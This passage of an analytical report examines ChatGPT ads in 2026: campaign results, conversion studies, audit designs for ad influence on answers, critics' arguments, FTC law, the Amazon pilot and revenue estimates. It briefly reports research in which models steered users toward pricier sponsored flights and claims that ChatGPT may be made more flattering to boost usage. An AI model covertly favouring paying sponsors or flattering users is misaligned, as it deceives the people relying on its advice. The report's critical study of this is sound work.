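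The figure for new customers is encouraging because people who have never used a company are less likely to have visited it without the ad. But the figure is based on visits, and the partner may have counted anyone it didn't recognize as new.

### What agencies and small advertisers found

MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that the announcement came several days after advertising agencies complained on LinkedIn about poor results. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* describes two of the campaigns in the table, those of the Canadian agency Choice OMG and the sales agency Cleverly. Localogy's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) covers a third, which the New York agency GrowthLine ran for a client. In the last campaign, SE Ranking, the company that sells ad tracking, advertised its own software in four countries, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On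 Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*.

| Campaign | Impressions | Clicks | CTR | Cost per click | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice OMG, June, $415 | Nearly 9,000 | 60 | About 0.6% | About $7 | No buyers |
| Cleverly, reported in August | Not reported | 57 | Not reported | Not reported | No conversions |
| GrowthLine, reported in August | Over 46,000 | 314 | 0.7% | $8.12 | One lead, for $2,550 |
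| SE Ranking, two weeks | Over 97,000 | 1,263 | 1.30% | Not reported | "Very few" sign-ups |

The two smallest campaigns got too few clicks for anyone to infer much about sales. GrowthLine got only one lead, so its true cost per lead could plausibly be anywhere from about $460 upwards. Agencies that earn their fees from managing Google ads may have some interest in seeing ChatGPT ads fail, although they could earn fees from managing those too.

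SE Ranking's result is more informative because it had many more clicks. The company's explanation is that the people it most wants to reach, such as heads of search marketing, tend to pay for ChatGPT and so see no ads. It also ran the test before it could use conversion data to improve the campaign, so the same ads might do better now.

Cleverly also complained that OpenAI reported 57 clicks, while Google Analytics, a widely used tool for counting website visitors, recorded fewer than 20 visits. OpenAI says such gaps can arise when a page doesn't finish loading, a visitor refuses tracking or a browser blocks the counting code. These causes could account for part of the difference, but a gap of two thirds is large enough for an advertiser to ask for an explanation. Another marketer wrote on LinkedIn that his own counts didn't always differ in the same direction. OpenAI's crawlers could explain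 some cases where analytics tools record more visits than OpenAI reports clicks, because the tools may count the crawlers' visits to a landing page as paid traffic. OpenAI doesn't charge for those visits.

Some agencies have had better experiences. Digiday reported in May that performance had surprised people once OpenAI managed to show their ads. The head of the Australian agency WiredCo said in AdNews' *Advertisers say ChatGPT Ads have closed the measurement gap* that visitors from ChatGPT ads sometimes stayed on a site four times as long as those from paid social media, but that there were still few of them. Long visits are a good sign for a travel company, whose customers have a lot to read, but they don't show whether those customers booked anything.

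INCRMNTAL (2026) announced what it called the first proof that ChatGPT ads work, apparently based on app-install data. The company sells incrementality measurement and connects to ChatGPT Ads, so it benefits if more companies buy the ads. Even if it is right about apps, the result may not apply to a $3,400 holiday, because people install apps far more readily than they spend that much money.

### Click-through rates and prices

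Broader figures put the click-through rate at around 1% or less. The Keyword reported 0.91% for the early pilot, about a seventh of the usual rate on Google Search. By August, PPC Land was quoting an overall rate of 0.68% from Similarweb, a web-traffic data company. The two figures come from different samples, so they don't show that the rate fell.

The comparison with Google is a little unfair because people go to Google to find a page to open, while ChatGPT's answer may give them everything they wanted before they reach the ad.

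In September, *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reported prices of $3 to $22 per click across advertisers. If 1% of visitors book, each booking costs $300 at the lowest price and $2,200 at the highest. An insurer might accept the higher cost for a customer who stays for ten years.

### The largest study so far

The best independent evidence comes from a team at two business schools, the Vienna University of Economics and Business and the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. They analysed 1,898 online shops with $16 billion in annual sales and nearly 10 billion visits between June 2025 and August 2026. Von Hoffman (2026), in *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*, summarizes the results, which include 102 shops that advertised in ChatGPT:

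| | ChatGPT ads | Google Search ads |
|---|---|---|
| Visits that led to a purchase | 0.37% | 1.17% |
| Revenue per visit | $0.89 | $2.45 |

The largest account with a publicly known price paid $1.72 a click. At that price, each dollar of advertising brings about 52 cents of sales. The researchers estimated that a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents to match the return from Google. That implies that a dollar spent on Google brings about $3.40 of sales, more than six times as much as a dollar spent on ChatGPT. If the invented travel company converted visitors at the shops' average rate instead of 1%, its 26,700 clicks would bring about 99 credited bookings, at roughly $1,000 each.

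Of the 102 advertisers, 82% recorded no purchases from the ads, but many of them may have bought only a few clicks. At a conversion rate of 0.37%, an advertiser with 187 clicks has an even chance of selling nothing. The averages are therefore more informative than the share of advertisers with no purchases.

The gap between Google and ChatGPT may also be smaller than it looks. Some of Google's ad clicks probably come from people who typed the shop's name and would have found it anyway, so the shop gains little by paying for them. ChatGPT's sales also leave out users who saw an ad there and bought later by another route. Measuring the real gap would require experiments like the regional test on both kinds of ad.

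But the researchers found that unpaid visits from ChatGPT fell after the ads appeared. They used the EU, which had no ads at the time, for comparison. If some people now click a shop's ad instead of a free link to the same shop, the shop is paying for visitors it used to get for free.

The study is still under peer review, and its data end just before Amazon's pilot began. It also covers shops, not travel companies. Still, it is far larger than any agency's test, and nobody has published comparable evidence in favour of the ads. A pilot tester that expects a much better return should have a specific reason, such as unusually profitable customers or a much lower price per click.

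Natural Intelligence might be such a case. In November, Gil-Dotan told Constantin that ChatGPT ads brought in more than 1% of the company's finance conversions. The company is one of the biggest buyers, with BestMoney alone accounting for nearly 14% of the ads SE Ranking collected in July. It has kept buying for months, which suggests it finds the ads worthwhile. But Gil-Dotan didn't say what the conversions cost, and 1% is still a small share.

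### Why Adobe's Prime Day figure isn't about ads

Articles about ChatGPT ads often cite a much more favourable figure. Adobe (2026), whose software many retailers use to analyse their visitors, found that shoppers who came from AI services during Prime Day, from 23 to 26 June, were 40% more likely to buy than those from other channels. A year earlier, they had been 23% less likely. Gmelch (2026), who works for the e-commerce software company Lengow, opens an article on ChatGPT ads with the 40% figure and then immediately discusses Amazon's Prime Day ads. Readers could easily conclude that the ads produced this result.

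Adobe counted shoppers who clicked on a link in an AI service, which Digital Commerce 360 describes as a link the AI recommended. If someone asks ChatGPT for a frying pan that works on an induction hob, it might compare three pans, explain why one suits them best and link to a shop. Anyone who follows that link has already read the reasons to buy the pan. An ad below the same answer, by contrast, appears because a company paid for it, and it may be for a different pan or something else.

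The Frankfurt and Vienna researchers found that unpaid visits from ChatGPT before the ads began led to a purchase 2.21% of the time, about six times the rate for visits from ads. Adobe's figure could therefore be correct even if most advertisers lose money.

The figure doesn't show that chatbots persuade people to buy, either. Someone who spent ten minutes asking about pans was probably close to buying one before ChatGPT recommended anything. Adobe compared these shoppers with people who arrived from email or social media, many of whom were only browsing.

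An earlier study by Christian Schulze and Maximilian Kaiser, covering 973 online shops from August 2024 to July 2025, was also less favourable to the unpaid links. Frankfurt School's *Where ChatGPT already works in online shopping* (2026) reports that less than 0.2% of the shops' visits came from AI chatbots, and that ChatGPT did worse than most established channels on the main performance measures. Schulze and Kaiser's paper, *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, found that conversion rates were rising. That fits Adobe's figures, which went from 23% below other channels in 2025 to 40% above them in 2026.

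An advertiser can easily make the same mistake with its own figures if it groups everyone who arrives from ChatGPT as "AI traffic". It should add a tracking label to its ad links so that people who followed a free recommendation don't make the paid clicks look better than they are.

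## Checking whether ads affect answers and users' trust

In the Vienna and Frankfurt researchers' data, visits from ChatGPT's unpaid links led to a purchase about six times as often as visits from its ads. Many advertisers would therefore pay for a place in the answer itself, but OpenAI says it doesn't sell one. If the Chicago parent suspected that a travel company had bought its way into ChatGPT's advice, they would have less reason to trust the advice or the ad below it.

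### What OpenAI promises

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promised to label ads, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT says. It also said that it doesn't optimize for time spent in ChatGPT and that it puts trust and user experience before revenue.

The promise that ads don't influence answers covers several claims, and each needs its own evidence:

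| Claim | What an outsider can test | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| An advertiser can't pay to change an answer | Whether ChatGPT recommends a company more often while its ads are running | Private agreements |
| The model that writes the answers has no access to the ads | Whether it can name the ad below its answer, and whether answers differ when there are no ads | Instructions that users can't read |
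| Ad income doesn't change how OpenAI trains and designs ChatGPT | Whether answers become more commercial over the years | The reason for any change |

OpenAI could train ChatGPT to steer conversations towards shopping because those conversations earn more, even if it rejected all paid recommendations and kept every ad away from the model.

### Paying to change an answer

On its help page, OpenAI says advertisers can't "shape, rank, or alter" ChatGPT's responses. The best public evidence on whether this is true comes from ads SE Ranking collected in July. The answer above the ad cited the advertiser as a source in 3.63% of cases, according to SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*. MediaPost reports that the figure was 11.53% in AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search.

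If OpenAI were selling places in its answers, the overlap would probably be larger. But an answer can recommend a hotel chain without citing the chain's website, and it may cite an advertiser only because the company is famous. A better test is whether a company appears in answers more often when it advertises.

An advertiser can run that test on itself. The invented travel company could toss a coin each week for 20 weeks to decide whether its ads run, and ask ChatGPT the same 50 holiday questions every week. That gives about 500 answers from weeks with ads and 500 from weeks without. If ChatGPT normally mentions the company in 10% of answers, the test would probably detect a rise to 16%, but not one to 11%. It would also miss any effect that takes months to appear.

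The company should keep its other marketing steady during the test, because businesses can influence answers without paying OpenAI. Some pay for web pages designed for chatbots to cite, a practice called generative engine optimization. *Position* (2026), a paper on the risks of this practice, proposes that chatbots label answers whose sources contain affiliate links or other signs of sponsorship. OpenAI's current "Sponsored" label covers only the ads it sells, so paid marketing may still have influenced an answer without the label.

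### Whether the model has access to the ads

OpenAI says ads run on separate systems from the model that writes the answers. The model can read an ad only if the user opens the ad's menu and selects "Ask ChatGPT".

A simple way to test whether ChatGPT can see the ads is to wait for one and then ask which company is advertising below its last answer. ChatGPT shouldn't have access to the ad, but it may guess correctly. Booking.com accounted for 62.57% of the travel ads in SE Ranking's collection, so a model that always guessed Booking.com would often be right about travel. An auditor should compare ChatGPT's score with that of someone who knows the market and can't see the ads. Even a low score wouldn't prove that ChatGPT can't see them, because OpenAI could have instructed the model not to discuss ads.

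A screenshot of ChatGPT recommending a resort, with an ad for the same resort below, is weak evidence that the ad influenced the answer, because the recommendation may have led to the ad. OpenAI's ad system takes the conversation into account, including ChatGPT's own replies when personalization is on.

People had similar suspicions before ChatGPT had ads. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes users' reports that ChatGPT had steered a conversation about sushi towards a nutrition programme, with a working link. An OpenAI engineer blamed hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. The paper notes that a commercial intention is technically difficult to rule out in such cases.

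Research shows that commercial instructions can change what a model recommends. In April 2026, a team from Princeton and the University of Washington tested 23 models, according to the marketing company Goodie. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that, after a gentle nudge from the operator, most of them recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper repeated the experiment with twelve models and found that users could counteract the nudge by briefly asking for a table.

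In both experiments, the researchers told the model about the sponsor, and the paid recommendation appeared inside the answer. OpenAI says neither happens in ChatGPT, so the results don't show that ChatGPT's answers favour advertisers. But they suggest that if OpenAI ever passed ads to the model, it shouldn't rely on the model to ignore them.

Ads can also reach a model through outside tools. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) examined servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to services such as shop search. It found evidence of ads on 579 of 101,363 open servers (0.57%). The ads are in the material the model receives before it answers, and only 9.3% of the 6,499 ads checked had an explicit sponsored label. Server operators insert most of these ads themselves, so OpenAI's separation of its own ads from its model doesn't keep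 them out. An auditor studying ChatGPT Ads should disconnect outside tools first.

### Comparing answers with and without ads

A fuller audit would compare ChatGPT's answers in accounts with and without ads. The auditor could create pairs of Free accounts, each pair based on the same invented user, and toss a coin to decide which account switches to OpenAI's Ads-Free option. The auditor would then ask both accounts the same questions at the same time from the same city, and record which companies each answer mentions, in what order, and how favorably.

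*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) describes a method in which AI agents play the users. The researchers define each invented user in advance from survey data. They compare results only within the same invented user, so any oddities in the agent's behaviour should largely cancel out.

Matching the accounts matters because ads don't reach everyone equally. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* covers an August study by Emma Lurie and three colleagues, who used 91 simulated accounts. The odds of getting an ad fell by about 2% for every extra $1,000 of household income linked to an account, so a $20,000 difference would lower the odds by about a third. The researchers could not say what caused this pattern. If the accounts with ads were poorer on average, ChatGPT might recommend cheaper hotels to them for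 reasons unrelated to the ads.

The auditor also has to use ChatGPT itself, because the API, the connection OpenAI offers to software developers, is easier to use but gives different answers. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 1,536 responses that several services gave to product questions. For the same question, ChatGPT and its API shared on average only 12% of their source websites. The recommended products also often changed when the researchers repeated a request, so a different hotel in one answer doesn't by itself show that an ad had an effect.

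Suppose ChatGPT mentions a booking site in 30% of answers without ads, and in 35% of answers that have the site's ad below them. If every answer in the ad group had that ad, the auditor would need about 1,400 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only a quarter had it, the groups would differ by just 1.25 percentage points, and the auditor would need about 21,000 answers per group.

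The auditor has to compare the whole groups, even though comparing only the answers that had ads with those that didn't would be less work. OpenAI's system places ads where a product seems relevant, and ChatGPT probably mentions more companies in those conversations even without ads.

The Ads-Free option is an imperfect comparison because it allows fewer messages and removes some tools, such as image generation. Sticking to short text questions would reduce the problem. Temporary Chats are also imperfect because they lack memory, and paid plans differ in even more ways. The auditor could compare two sets of Ads-Free accounts to see how much they differ when ads can't be the reason.

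Lurie and her colleagues showed that an audit of this size is feasible by running more than 127,000 conversations and collecting 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers. They found the ads "clearly separated" from ChatGPT's text, which supports OpenAI's claim about layout but doesn't show whether the ads affected the wording of the answers above them. In November, Pouryousef and colleagues knew of no other audit of ads in a working chatbot. Nobody appears to have published the comparison with Ads-Free accounts yet.

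### Changes the audit would miss

Both accounts in each pair presumably use the same underlying model. If OpenAI trained that model to suggest products more often to create more chances to show ads, the answers would change in both accounts. For example, if the share of answers mentioning products rose from 30% this year to 45% in two years' time in both groups, the audit would find no difference between the groups in either year.

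Repeating the audit every few months would show the rise but not its cause. For example, *ChatGPT changed their algorithm 46 days before announcing ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, analysed 206,412 ChatGPT responses and found that the average number of citations rose from 5.7 to 10.4, starting at the beginning of December 2025. It concluded that OpenAI was preparing for ads. That's possible, but it reads too much into the change. More citations also make answers easier to check, and OpenAI often changes ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to advertising.

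Comparing ChatGPT with a chatbot that has no ads would help only a little, since that chatbot's developer also keeps changing it. To find the cause of a change in ChatGPT's answers, someone would need to see what OpenAI rewards in training and which measures it uses to decide whether to release a new version. *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that without access to the training data or fine-tuning (later training that adjusts a model's behaviour), users can't check whether answers subtly favour one product. An independent auditor with access to OpenAI's records could do much better, as could a court.

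If a commercial bias got into the model, it might be hard to remove. *Advertising in AI systems* (2025) says developers still need practical ways to take sponsored content out of a trained model.

### The critics' argument

The economic pressure behind such changes is the main concern of Zoë Hitzig, who spent two years as a researcher at OpenAI. She resigned on 9 February, the day the ads began, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She explained why in a New York Times essay, which also appeared as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

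1. People have told ChatGPT extraordinarily private things, partly because they believed it had no hidden agenda.
2. Advertising that draws on those conversations could manipulate people in ways nobody yet knows how to understand or prevent.
3. OpenAI's first ads will probably follow its rules, but the ad business gives it strong incentives to override them later.
4. Facebook promised users control over their data and votes on its policies, then abandoned those commitments under pressure from advertising.
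5. OpenAI may already be slipping, since it reportedly optimizes for the number of daily users, probably by making ChatGPT more flattering.

Hitzig doesn't object to all advertising. She wants independent overseers with binding power over how OpenAI uses conversations for ads. She also suggests charging businesses extra to pay for free access, or putting users' data under the control of a cooperative.

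Her prediction about the rules has partly come true. Ten months later, OpenAI still labels its ads and keeps them apart from answers, but it has loosened its limits on where ads may appear. In January it planned to start with ads at the bottom of answers, and it is now also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. These changes don't break its promise that ads won't influence answers, but they do show that OpenAI changes the surrounding rules as the business grows.

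The point about flattery is weaker evidence against advertising, because the reported focus on daily users predates the ads, and a company that sells subscriptions also wants people to come back every day. Ads could still strengthen that incentive, since each extra conversation is another chance to show one.

Anthropic, which makes the rival chatbot Claude, argues in *Claude is a space to think* that even ads kept separate from answers are a problem. In its example, a user mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads can explore stress or habits, while one that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell. Ads below the answer wouldn't have to change that advice directly, but Anthropic says they would still encourage a company to maximize how long people stay and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. It adds that ad-supported products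 have tended to blur the boundaries around advertising over time, and that developers don't fully understand how the goals they set affect a model's behaviour.

Anthropic benefits if people distrust ads in ChatGPT, since it sells subscriptions to a competing service. EMARKETER's *Anthropic bets on trust over ads in AI chat* reports that Anthropic promoted its ad-free position in a Super Bowl campaign that implicitly contrasted Claude with ad-supported rivals. Hitzig notes that Claude has a small fraction of ChatGPT's users and a completely different revenue strategy, so Anthropic's decision to do without ads is weak evidence about whether OpenAI could afford to. Anthropic acknowledges that other companies might reasonably choose differently, and says it would explain its reasons if it had to reconsider.

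People who don't sell chatbots have made similar arguments. *Advertising Will Change AI*, an essay on the website of the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, warns that advertisers become a second customer, "the one with the real money".

### OpenAI's reply and its trust measures

OpenAI responds that ads pay for free access. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and most alternatives to ads would mean tighter limits or higher prices for some of them. Hitzig accepts that ad revenue can help people who couldn't otherwise afford the best AI. Users who dislike ads can pay for a higher plan or accept fewer free messages.

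Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* concludes from a consumer panel that most people will put up with ads in return for free access. But the panelists were wary of ads that blur the line between information and promotion, so they may not tolerate ads inside the answer. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling", according to Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026).

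OpenAI also says the ads haven't damaged trust. In an update on 26 March, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said users rarely dismissed ads. On 31 August, it wrote that its measures of trust, relevance and overall experience had "remained strong" during the expansion to other countries. Neither statement includes a figure, the questions OpenAI asked, the number of people it studied or the group it compared them with.

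The August wording is also weaker than March's. A score that fell from 80 to 75 could still be strong, but the drop would hardly count as no impact.

Even a steady trust score is hard to interpret without knowing who was in the sample. Suppose 100 users rate their trust in ChatGPT at an average of 7 out of 10. After ads appear, ten users who rated it 3 leave or switch to a version without ads. The average among the remaining 90 rises to about 7.4, although none of them trusts ChatGPT more. A low dismissal rate is ambiguous too, because people can ignore an ad without dismissing it.

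OpenAI could test whether ads affect trust by withholding them from a random group of users and publishing the trust scores of both groups, including people who later left ChatGPT. This would be far easier for OpenAI than for an outsider because it controls who gets ads. The result still wouldn't show that the answers were unbiased, since people who don't notice any influence have no reason to lose trust.

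### Whether people notice the label

When ads first appeared in ChatGPT in February, MediaPost's *Marketers starting to identify first ChatGPT ads* reported that they had a prominent company icon and a "Sponsored" label. No public experiment appears to have measured how many users notice that label or understand what it covers.

Most research on users' reactions concerns ads inside the reply. In an early experiment, *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), many participants noticed the ads because the replies differed from those they were used to getting from ChatGPT. Far more participants typed messages to ask about the ads or try to remove them than clicked the link that disclosed the advertising. If ChatGPT's users do the same, they may be confused, because ChatGPT by default has no information about the ad on their screen.

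*LLMAdBench* (2026), a more recent design, asks people to compare two versions of a response containing an ad and choose the one in which the ad is easier to notice. People also answer separate questions about which version seems more trustworthy and which ad they would be more likely to click. Separate questions are useful because a very visible ad could still seem pushy. Here too, the ads are part of the response, so a researcher would have to adapt the test for ads below it.

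Such a test should also measure whether participants think someone paid for the recommendation in the answer. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT expressed a personal preference in 79% of its responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. If ChatGPT tells the Chicago parent which resort it would choose and an ad for another resort follows, the parent may remember both as ChatGPT's suggestions. The parent might also conclude that the first resort paid to be recommended. The label could cause either mistake if people notice it but don't understand where the ad begins.

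*Position* warns that too much labelling can backfire. It recommends experiments that vary the labels' wording and placement and measure what people understand.

### What US law requires

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main rule, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits deceptive business practices. According to Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services*, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and affect their decision about a product. The FTC expects a clear and conspicuous disclosure where people might not recognize an ad.

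A readable "Sponsored" label directly on an ad below the answer probably meets this standard, but a label in pale grey type that most people overlook might not. If a hotel paid to be recommended in the answer itself and users weren't told, that would very likely be deceptive, because people would take the recommendation for independent advice.

OpenAI tells users that ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and some people presumably rely on this when they decide what to buy. If the statement were false, the FTC could treat it as deceptive even if every ad were clearly labeled.

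The closest official action in 2026 came in July, when the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about companies that distort their AI systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological purposes. The announcement doesn't mention advertising, but parts of the reasoning could apply to it. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC seeks comment on AI accuracy policy statement* explains that the FTC starts from how AI companies market their products, as tools that give the best answer they can. Secretly favouring a hotel that pays would contradict that marketing too.

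Companies could reduce their legal risk by disclosing the steering prominently. Inside Privacy's *FTC seeks comment on proposed policy statement addressing AI accuracy* says that a sentence in the terms of service wouldn't be enough. The proposal is also more lenient toward errors caused by the technology's limits than toward deliberate steering. In a case like the sushi conversation, the FTC would therefore have to find out whether anyone intended the recommendation, which would probably require OpenAI's internal records.

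No US agency appears to have brought a case over the labels on chatbot ads in 2026. Senator Markey's January letter dealt with such ads directly, but it doesn't bind OpenAI. The EU has more specific rules. Under Article 26 of its Digital Services Act, platforms must label every ad, name the advertiser behind it and tell users the main reasons it was shown to them.

### What changes when Amazon sells the ads

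The stated rules are the same for ads bought through Amazon, and nothing public suggests that Amazon's staff can influence what ChatGPT writes.

The pilot brings in more advertisers, and it gives Amazon, as well as OpenAI, an interest in what people buy after talking to ChatGPT. Amazon sells ads for others, but it also runs a shop whose products compete for a place in ChatGPT's answers. It can offer OpenAI much more in return for better treatment than a small advertiser can, and the contract between the two companies is private.

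Amazon's restrictions now largely keep items from its store out of ChatGPT's recommendations. If those items began to appear soon after the pilot expanded, people would suspect a deal, but Amazon might simply have removed its restrictions. Researchers could record which shops ChatGPT recommends now as a baseline and, if Amazon's items later appeared, check whether Amazon had changed its rules for automated visitors.

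A tester can also run the coin-toss experiment on its own brand, but Amazon's staff would have to switch the campaign on or off each week. The person who records ChatGPT's answers shouldn't know which weeks have ads, because knowing could make them too quick to count a vague mention of "Delta packages".

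## What the deal and the revenue figures show about the two companies

The contract behind the pilot is private, but the companies' finances give some idea of why each signed it. Amazon already runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. OpenAI has sold ads only since February and wants to show investors that it can make money from people who use ChatGPT for free.

### From $100 million to $3 billion

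On 31 August, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Ads had reached an annualized run rate of $1 billion, less than 200 days after the launch. In March it had claimed a run rate of $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate* (2026). That is an increase from about $8 million a month to about $83 million.

Amazon sold nearly $70 billion of ads in 2025, or about $190 million a day. At August's pace, OpenAI's ad revenue for a full year would equal what Amazon earned from ads in a little over five days.

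AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Hit A $1 Billion Run Rate* says that run rates can mislead, as when an ice cream brand bases its projections on July sales, but that they can be useful for a business that keeps growing. OpenAI told AdExchanger that the $1 billion excludes free advertising credits. Many advertisers have received these credits, so including them would have made the business look bigger than it was.

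OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement which period's revenue it used to calculate the annual run rate. A run rate of $1 billion could come from a month with $83 million of revenue or a single day with $2.7 million.

Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, gave newer figures in early December, saying the business had been running at $2 billion before the holidays and had reached $3 billion with Cyber Monday, 30 November. Axios (2026) listed her as a speaker at its San Francisco summit on 3 December, and the Argentine business site iProUP mentions her appearance there in *OpenAI gana millones con la publicidad de ChatGPT* (2026).

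Reports of her remarks differ on what the $3 billion figure is based on. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) describes it as the pace after the Cyber Monday spike, which could mean that the pace lasted. According to iProUP and InternetUA's *OpenAI шукає нові джерела прибутку на тлі уповільнення зростання доходів* (2026), Friar said the figure came from that one day's sales.

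| Date | Annualized run rate | Revenue per day | Period scaled up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | $100 million | $0.3 million | Not stated |
| 31 August | $1 billion | $2.7 million | Not stated |
| November, before the holidays | $2 billion | $5.5 million | Not stated |
| Cyber Monday | $3 billion | $8.2 million | Reportedly one day |

Cyber Monday therefore brought in about $2.7 million more than an ordinary day in November, which added $1 billion to the run rate. Shops spend heavily on ads that day, and many cut back once the sales end. Friar warned that it was too early to know whether the pace would last, so the $2 billion figure is the better guide to the size of the business.

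Even by that figure, revenue doubled in about two and a half months. Monthly percentage growth slowed from roughly 56% between March and August to 32% between August and mid-November, which is normal as a business gets bigger, but growth in dollars sped up.

Much of the growth came from selling ads in more countries and to more companies. The ads were available in just over 40 countries at the end of August, and iProUP now puts the number at 89. The run rate per advertiser averaged about $50,000 a year in August and less than $20,000 in November, based on about 20,000 advertisers in late August and more than 100,000 by October. The later average is too low if the count includes companies that tried the ads once and left, but it suggests that most of the new customers are small.

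OpenAI has also worked harder to sell the ads. In October, The Information's *OpenAI Accelerates Ad Sprint With Meta Hires, Slashed Prices* described a "flurry of new products and tools" for advertisers. At lower prices, OpenAI has to show more ads to earn the same amount. That makes its revenue growth more impressive, but the growth may be harder to keep up.

John Battelle, who wrote a book about Google's rise, was less impressed by the August announcement. In *Comparing OpenAI’s Ad Platform to Early Google and Facebook Growth* (2026), he calls it "thirsty" and says OpenAI hopes to repeat Google's success. Google needed around three years to reach similar revenue after it launched its ad-buying tool in 2000. OpenAI was faster in large part because ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of users when it showed its first ad, while Google was building its audience and its ad business at the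 same time.

### What the ads probably earned in 2026

OpenAI hasn't published the ads' actual revenue for the year. Assuming that the run rate rose in a straight line between known figures gives a rough estimate. The estimated revenue for each period is the average run rate multiplied by the number of days and divided by 365.

Between 26 March and 31 August, for example, the run rate rose from $0.1 billion to $1 billion, so the average was $0.55 billion. The period lasted 158 days, which gives $0.55 billion × 158 ÷ 365, or about $238 million. The other periods work the same way:

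| Period | Average run rate | Days | Estimated revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February to 26 March | $0.05 billion | 45 | $6 million |
| 26 March to 31 August | $0.55 billion | 158 | $238 million |
| 31 August to 15 November | $1.5 billion | 76 | $312 million |
| 15 November to 31 December, low case | $2 billion | 46 | $252 million |
| 15 November to 31 December, high case | $2.84 billion | 46 | $358 million |

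In the low case, Cyber Monday is a one-day exception, the run rate stays at $2 billion, and the total for 2026 is about $810 million. In the high case, the run rate climbs to $3 billion by 30 November and stays there for the rest of the year, which brings the total to about $910 million.

The estimate depends on a few assumptions. Friar didn't give an exact date for the $2 billion, saying only that it was less than a month before Cyber Monday. Choosing 1 November instead of 15 November raises the estimate by $20–40 million. If revenue grew by a steady percentage between the known figures instead of in a straight line, the total would be about $80 million lower. These choices don't change the result much, provided OpenAI's figures are accurate.

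The only outside check comes from AdClarity, which estimates how much companies spend on ads. It put spending on ChatGPT ads at $70.7 million in October, iProUP reports. The straight-line method gives about $137 million for the same month, nearly twice as much. AdClarity's figure works out to about $850 million a year, less than the run rate OpenAI announced in August.

AdClarity probably missed some of the spending. iProUP notes that the figure doesn't represent OpenAI's global revenue, and OpenAI says a growing share of its ad income comes from outside the United States. Outsiders also have trouble counting ads that appear only in private conversations. The gap is still large enough that investors will want to see audited accounts.

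OpenAI is going to fall far short of the $2.5 billion in 2026 ad revenue that it projected in April. EMARKETER's analyst Nate Elliot said after the August announcement that OpenAI would miss its goals "by a country mile", and the figures since then support him. By the straight-line estimate, OpenAI had earned about $244 million from ads by the end of August. If every day from September to December had been as good as Cyber Monday, it would have earned another $1 billion, bringing the total to about $1.25 billion, or half the target.

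Headlines about the $3 billion can be misleading because that figure exceeds the $2.5 billion target, which was for revenue earned over the whole year.

OpenAI's target for ad revenue in 2030 is $100 billion, more than Amazon's entire ad revenue in 2025. OpenAI expects about $0.85 billion in 2026, so it would have to more than triple its ad revenue every year for four years. EMARKETER expects all AI chatbots together to sell only $5.41 billion of ads in the United States in 2030. The forecast covers one country and the target covers the world, so both could be right despite a wide gap, but they could hardly differ by a factor of 18 unless the rest of the world spent far more than the United States.

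ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so a run rate of $2 billion comes to less than $2 a year per user. Reaching $100 billion with the same number of users would require an average of nearly $100 a year per user, including those who pay for plans without ads and those in countries where advertisers spend little.

### Why OpenAI needs the ads to grow

Ads are still a small part of OpenAI's income. Its total annualized revenue passed $40 billion in August, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (2026), so ads accounted for less than 2.5% of it. The total was roughly $50 billion at the end of November, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Ads accounted for $2 billion of that, which raised their share to about 4%.

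These shares are approximate because the two run rates may not measure the same thing. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI calculates the total by adding the money from active subscriptions in a month or quarter to a yearly projection of what customers will spend on usage. OpenAI declined to explain its method to Fortune. For the full year, OpenAI projects about $35 billion in total revenue, according to EconoTimes. Ads would make up between 2% and 3% of that.

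The total had hardly moved since the end of September and was about 20% below OpenAI's internal expectations. The Journal's sources partly blamed the poor reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2. If ads added around half a billion dollars to the run rate in those two months while the total stayed flat, OpenAI's other income may have shrunk slightly, but the published figures are too heavily rounded to confirm this.

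A growing ad business is therefore more useful to OpenAI than its size suggests. When the Journal asked about the slowdown, a spokesman replied that advertising was "scaling rapidly". He also mentioned cybersecurity products, and told Fortune that the run rate of sales to businesses had doubled in the third quarter.

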